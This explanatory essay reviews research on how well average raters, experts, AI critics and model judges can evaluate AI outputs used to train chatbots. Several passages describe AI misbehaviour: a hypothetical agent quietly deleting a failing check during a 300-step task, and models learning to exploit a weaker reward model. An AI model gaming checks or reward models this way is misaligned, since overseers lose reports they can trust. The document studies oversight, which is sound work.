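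*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a later study of one model, found that a chatbot can persuade people with mostly accurate claims. Of the claims it made, 95.7% scored above the researchers' threshold for accuracy. This may not be true of every model, because an earlier study led by Hackenburg found that the most persuasive models and prompts produced less accurate claims. Even at 95.7%, raters would still have many errors to catch. If a reply makes 20 claims and errors are independent, there is about a 58% chance that at least one falls below the threshold.

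The amount of information AI provides seems to explain much of its advantage. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. This may be related to the preference for long answers on LMArena, since a rater given 294 words full of claims can't check most of them before choosing. Laboratories could test this by limiting both outputs to the same short length and seeing whether raters become more accurate.

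Comparisons also give raters some protection that the people in these conversations didn't have. A rater usually sees two outputs, and if both are equally persuasive, persuasiveness doesn't favor either one. But if the worse output is more persuasive, most raters will make the same mistake.

### Research papers and long agent runs

AI agents, models that carry out many steps by themselves, now produce work that takes far longer to check than a chat reply. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

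So some experts could still find serious fault with a frontier model's work in July 2026. Two cases are too few to estimate how often they would succeed, and the original researchers may have been inclined to prefer their own approach. They had already worked on the same questions, so this is a poor example of checking that takes little effort, and it partly supports Wentworth's view that judging such work can require the same knowledge as doing it. A complete paper with working code might have impressed an average rater.

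Long runs are difficult to judge even when no single step requires expertise. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions to build a spreadsheet, and in one of them it deletes a check that kept failing. A rater who reads 30 actions at random has a 10% chance of seeing the deletion. Reading all 300 at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes. If she looks only at the finished spreadsheet, she may notice that a column is missing, but not that the check was deleted.

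A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* argued that long tasks are full of small judgement calls, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention. The difficult decisions are therefore spread throughout the work, so a laboratory can't send just the difficult part to an expert. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the bad behaviour of current models to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, though this is its author's expectation, not a measured result.

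One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. A program can check every step if the proof is in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended, and that usually takes a mathematician.

Instruction following is relatively easy to check, like a completed Sudoku. Anyone who reads carefully can see whether a model wrote five items when asked for five, or replied in Spanish when asked to. Raters' mistakes here are more likely to come from low effort than from low ability, and this was probably true of the board game mistake in HH-RLHF.

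The table covers raters working alone, without help from a model.

| Task | What an average rater can judge | What they are likely to miss | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Whether a reply sounds warm, rude or flattering | Harm from flattery they enjoy, and effects that build up over many conversations | Moderately. The GPT-4o update shows the risk, but Coyne's case for using ordinary people is philosophical. |
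| Instruction following | Visible requirements, such as length, format and language | Requirements that use specialist terms | Mostly by reasoning. Yeh and colleagues found careless mistakes on easy requests, but didn't measure ability. |
| Factual answers | Common knowledge, and whether a quoted source supports a claim | Specialist errors, and false claims from sources that look reliable | Well for hard science questions, where GPQA's non-experts scored 34%. Weakly for everyday questions. |
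| Code | Whether a finished program does what they can see and try | Security holes and failures on unusual inputs | Moderately. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators who could program approved 30–48% of the incorrect programs, but there were only ten of them. |
| Proofs | Whether the explanation is readable | Whether each step is valid | Weakly. GPQA suggests that non-experts would struggle, but it didn't test proofs. |
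| Long agent runs | Whether the final product has the obvious features requested | Bad steps along the way, and problems that appear later | Weakly. The evidence is mostly argument, including Redwood Research's, and the two cases from Kirgis and colleagues involved experts. |

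## What changes when raters are experts or have AI help?

A laboratory that wants better judgements than an average rater gives alone can hire experts, give raters help from AI, or let a model do the judging. Each of these options also changes effort and working conditions. If experts do better, for example, that doesn't show that average raters lacked ability unless the details of the comparison rule out these other causes.

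### Why laboratories pay for experts

Elon Musk's company xAI switched to experts abruptly. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, mainly generalist "tutors". The company announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. A month later, Mercor said that more than 30,000 experts worked through it and earned over $85 an hour on average, far more than GlobalLogic was paying Google's raters.

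Mercor's figures are self-reported. It also said it paid experts more than $1.5 million a day, which at $85 an hour is an average of about 35 minutes of work a day for each expert. Many must therefore work only occasionally. A doctor who rates answers for a few hours a week is probably less tired and bored than someone who does it all day against a deadline, so her ratings might be better even on questions where her medical knowledge doesn't help.

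Higher pay and stricter screening could also explain some of the experts' advantage. Experts get different tasks too, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with that of average raters.

Cost could also explain xAI's decision to dismiss the tutors. AI feedback is so much cheaper that even a perfectly accurate average rater is poor value on items a model can judge equally well. If that was xAI's reason, the dismissals are evidence of what models can now do rather than of any lack of ability or effort among the tutors.

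A direct test would have experts and average raters judge the same pairs of outputs, with the same pay, time and instructions. Researchers would train a reward model on each group's labels, use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and compare the copies on tasks with verified answers. Laboratories may have done this privately, but a published comparison is hard to find. Comparing only the labels, as Freitag and colleagues did with crowd workers and translators, doesn't show which group's labels would train the better model, because training can cancel some errors and amplify others.

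Whether experts are worth their higher price probably depends on the kind of error average raters make. Suppose an expert costs $85 an hour, an average rater costs $20, and both take equally long over each item. One expert judgement costs as much as 4.25 average ones. If signal strength is measured by (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a rater is right, an expert who is right 90% of the time provides a signal of 0.64, and 4.25 judgements from average raters who are right 70% of the time provide a combined 0.68. If the errors are random, the laboratory does about equally well with either. But on misleading items, where only 30% of average raters are right, the extra judgements make the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer, so the expert is worth the money.

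### A critic that finds bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried giving raters AI help. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code. It reads a question and a model's answer, quotes parts of the answer, and explains what is wrong with them.

Researchers need to know where the bugs are to measure whether a critic catches them, so OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors also described each bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate empty lists, but the contractor changed it to create one list and refer to it several times. The result looks correct when printed, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. OpenAI also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug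 at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one found the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. OpenAI trained a reward model on their overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. Raters agreed more when they could see the description of the bug. Checking whether a critique mentions a known bug is much easier than finding the bug, so contractors who might have missed it could still provide a useful training signal.

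The test compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and took a median of about 50 minutes to write each review. In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it.

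| Reviewer | Serious problems caught | Nitpicks and invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
| Contractors editing CriticGPT's review | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors who had CriticGPT's review often deleted some of its comments but rarely added their own. They helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, though they could have kept some comments because they trusted CriticGPT.

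A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated several reviews of each answer and chose the one with the highest score, which was its reward plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer reviews. They didn't know which balance would be best for RLHF, because testing each setting would have meant repeating all the data collection and training.

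The best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms probably depends on the rater. Imagine 100 programs, of which 20 have a serious bug. A cautious critic catches 12 of the bugs and wrongly criticises 8 good programs. An aggressive one catches 17 but wrongly criticises 32. A rater who always believes the critic will misjudge 16 programs with the cautious critic and 35 with the aggressive one. If she can recognise nine out of ten false alarms, those numbers fall to about 9 and 6. An able rater can therefore get more out of an aggressive critic, while a less able one might do better with no critic.

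McAleese and colleagues concluded that models had already passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. When they read the contractors' reviews to see why the contractors had caught fewer bugs, the first cause they listed was that the reviews were shorter. The next two causes were more about ability: the contractors lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the bugs were difficult.

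The contractors spent 50 minutes on each task, so their reviews may have been short because they didn't see the problems, not because they made little effort. The ranking was also based on the researchers' impressions, not an experiment. Paying some contractors a bonus for each real bug they found would have shown whether a lack of effort explained the short reviews.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it found a problem, OpenAI asked people to look at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

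Those raters could apparently recognise flaws that other raters had missed, once a critique pointed them out. But CriticGPT had picked out these answers as bad, so the 24% and the 6% may describe different sets of answers. Some raters may also have lowered the rating because the critique was persuasive. Even where the flaw was real, the first rater could have missed it through carelessness or not knowing what to look for, and a critique helps with both.

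McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, now an old model, mostly on short pieces of code, not on the long runs of 2026's agents. They measured only whether reviews improved and assumed that better reviews would produce a better model, but they warned that a critic could replace people's biases with its own.

### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has tested more carefully which kinds of AI help improve raters' judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters recruited through Prolific to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. These raters could search the web and had been filtered for general competence, but not for fact-checking skill. Higher-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

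The researchers also built an AI system for the same task. It splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, selects quotations and reaches a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

| Method | Accuracy on all the sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
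| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was more accurate overall, but its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. It got 60.5% of these right, while the raters' majority vote got 71.3% right. Giving these sentences to people therefore raised accuracy on them by 10.8 points, which produces the 1.6-point overall gain in the table. That gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences, although a range of other cutoffs also improved accuracy.

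The raters were useful here because they were better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure, even though they weren't better overall. This depended on the researchers knowing which cases those were. If the model was confidently wrong, its mistakes would never be sent to a person.

Next, Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences, giving each to a separate group of raters. Another group worked without help. Some groups saw search results and quotations, and others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw arguments for both verdicts.

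Only the version that showed raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences. These raters got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% without help. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and they did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got up to 86% right when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

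*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had described this danger earlier. If an AI assistant has "spoon-fed" a rater the answer with a persuasive explanation, the rater might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person. A quotation, by contrast, saves the rater from having to find a source but leaves her to decide what it means. If quotations help, part of her difficulty was in finding evidence rather than judging it, perhaps because she lacked the patience to search or didn't know how.

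The result for quotations could be due to luck. Even if none of the nine versions had worked, there would have been roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good. Some of the jump from 89.3% to 91.3% could also have come from practice, because Jain and colleagues collected the unaided ratings first and the aided ones later, after many of the raters had done more fact-checking.

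A later round of the study makes this more plausible. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The AI scored 87.7%, so they closed more than half the gap without becoming experts. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but the raters also seem to have slowed down, from about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first round to 4.6 in the last. The last figure is an average that includes groups with AI material to read, so unaided raters may not have taken longer. Still, some of the improvement could be due to greater effort, or to less successful raters not coming back. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to practise first and fixing the time per sentence.

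### Making a little expertise go further

If good judgement is scarce or expensive, a laboratory might do better to buy less of it and use it well. Ye and Benton tested this on their story-writing and experiment-planning tasks. A strong language model played the expert, and a weaker one learned to imitate its assessments and served as the reward model.

Training directly against the weaker model's judgments soon failed, because the model being trained learned to produce outputs that the weaker model rated highly but the expert did not. Ye and Benton therefore collected new expert assessments at intervals during training and used them to update the reward model. This let the expert correct the reward model on the outputs the language model had just learned to produce, including those that exploited the reward model in new ways.

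For the experiment plans, this recovered all of the improvement that the expert could have produced by scoring every output, with about a tenth as many expert assessments. For the stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the assessments, and all of it with a third. Putting the expert's advice in the reward model's instructions instead of retraining the model worked much less well. It recovered about 35% of the improvement on the experiment plans, no better than the 39% recovered using the weaker model without an expert.

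The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. On the stories, a reward model trained only on scores held up poorly, and the language model learned to exploit it within 200 steps of each update. A reward model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. A comment such as "the twist contradicts the second paragraph" identifies a specific flaw, which the reward model would have to infer from a score of 62. This is another reason comparing experts with average raters on single choices might undervalue experts, who may have more to say about why an answer is bad.

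If people made a tenth of 100,000 assessments, at half an hour each and $85 an hour, those 10,000 assessments would cost $425,000, which a large laboratory could afford. That would weaken the claim by Casper and colleagues that the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback is a fundamental problem.

But the "experts" were Claude Opus models, whose repeated scores for the same story usually differed by only 4 or 5 points out of 100 and weren't affected by boredom. Human experts, such as the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues, disagree a lot, and a reward model might learn less from ten people with different tastes than from one consistent judge. The method can also only get more out of an expert's existing ability to judge the work, so it doesn't help where nobody has that ability.

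Forum AI builds automated evaluations from the judgements of human experts. Its white paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), describes the process for news. Senior experts assess real model outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. Forum AI turns the explanations into written standards, has other experts use those standards to label examples, and adjusts an AI judge until it reproduces the labels.

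One standard sorts the sources a model cites into six types, such as scholarly work, journalism and commercial content, and another identifies outlets under state control. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards applied them to new examples and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge then matched the experts' agreed labels well, scoring 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

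Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of judging sources, without the experts' standards or labels. In identifying bad sources, the judge with the experts' standards had an agreement of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' methods. They conclude that ability alone can't replace expert guidance.

That conclusion goes too far. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. An agent that had never seen their definition would probably draw the line elsewhere, even if it knew a lot about the news. The test shows that the agents didn't guess the panel's rules, but not whether they could follow them. Average raters might have failed for the same reason, but Goldfarb and colleagues didn't include any.

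An interesting follow-up would be to give average raters the same written standards. If they could apply them as well as the two experts did, this part of the experts' advantage would come from better instructions, and the laboratory would need experts only to write the standards. If they couldn't, that would be much better evidence that the job needs an expert.

### Replacing the rater with a model

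Before replacing raters with AI feedback, a laboratory should check that the model judges at least as well as the raters do, but it often has no correct answers to check against. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses other raters' judgments instead.

The laboratory has at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. It then leaves out one person and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. Suppose four raters decide whether a reply is supportive, and Ana is the one left out. Two of the others say yes and one says no. If Ana says no and the model says yes, the model does better on that item. If Ana and the model give the same answer, both get credit.

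Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and ρ_Ana the share on which she does at least as well as the model. The model beats Ana if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

ρ_model > ρ_Ana − ε

The allowance ε lets the model do slightly worse than a rater because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost more. The laboratory repeats the comparison for every rater and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

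They tried six GPT-4o-generation models on ten datasets. With simple instructions, at least one model passed on all four datasets labelled by crowd workers and all three labelled by skilled raters, but on only one of the three labelled by experts. Adding a few examples to the instructions let models pass on a second expert dataset. This suggests that AI feedback replaced average raters more easily than experts, even though models got a more generous allowance when compared with experts. But the tasks also differed, ranging from sorting restaurant reviews to assessing emotional support.

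No model passed on the remaining dataset, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, this one is the closest to the comparisons used in RLHF. But it had only 120 items, with about two labels each, so the test had little chance of detecting a model that was good enough.

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which companies often don't arrange. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall to about 0.21.

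The researchers tested 18 models, including some released in 2026, on 20 datasets. With the best instructions for each model, 95 of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the persuasion or loneliness dataset. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model that replaced its raters on one task can replace them on another.

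A model can pass either test without being right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed options, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If most raters believe the myth about losing body heat through the head, the test will favor a model that repeats it over one that answers correctly. So when average raters lack ability, the test can reject the judge that a laboratory most needs. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model is a problem for any test that relies on human labels.

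Careless raters have the opposite effect and make it easy for a model to pass. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time, with random errors, agree on 58% of two-way choices. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them on 66%, which is more than they agree with each other. A pass could therefore mean that the raters weren't trying, and paying them to try might be another solution.

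Where the correct answers were known, more accurate models did tend to pass. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets consists of small photographs with known contents, which the average person labelled correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least this accurate, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people are good at this task and usually careful with it, so the result can't show what happens when raters are less able or less careful.

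### How many human labels can a model save?

A laboratory could also keep some human labels and use them to correct a model judge. For example, to estimate how often a new model answers correctly, it could have the judge mark a very large number of answers and people mark a small random sample of them. It would then use the differences between the judge's marks and the human marks on that sample to correct the judge's average. The laboratory needs fewer human labels than it would without the judge, because it uses them only to measure the judge's mistakes.

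*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no correction method can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own, so it is wrong about one answer in ten, as often as the model is. In the usual kind of correction, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. Here that share is 0.39, so the laboratory needs about 610 human labels instead of 1,000, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers.

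A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model saves nothing. A model that marks its own answers by this method will approve all of them, so its marks don't show which are wrong. Using a different model as the judge may not solve this, because the study of Colombian law found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer.

The limit applies to measuring a model's accuracy, not to training it, and it disappears if the judge is more accurate than the model. But an older model may not be more accurate than a laboratory's newest one. The human labels also have to be correct. An average rater could supply correct labels for questions about small towns near their home. For a new proof, a laboratory might need 500 judgements by mathematicians instead of 1,000, but it couldn't replace those with judgements by 10,000 people who can't follow the proof.
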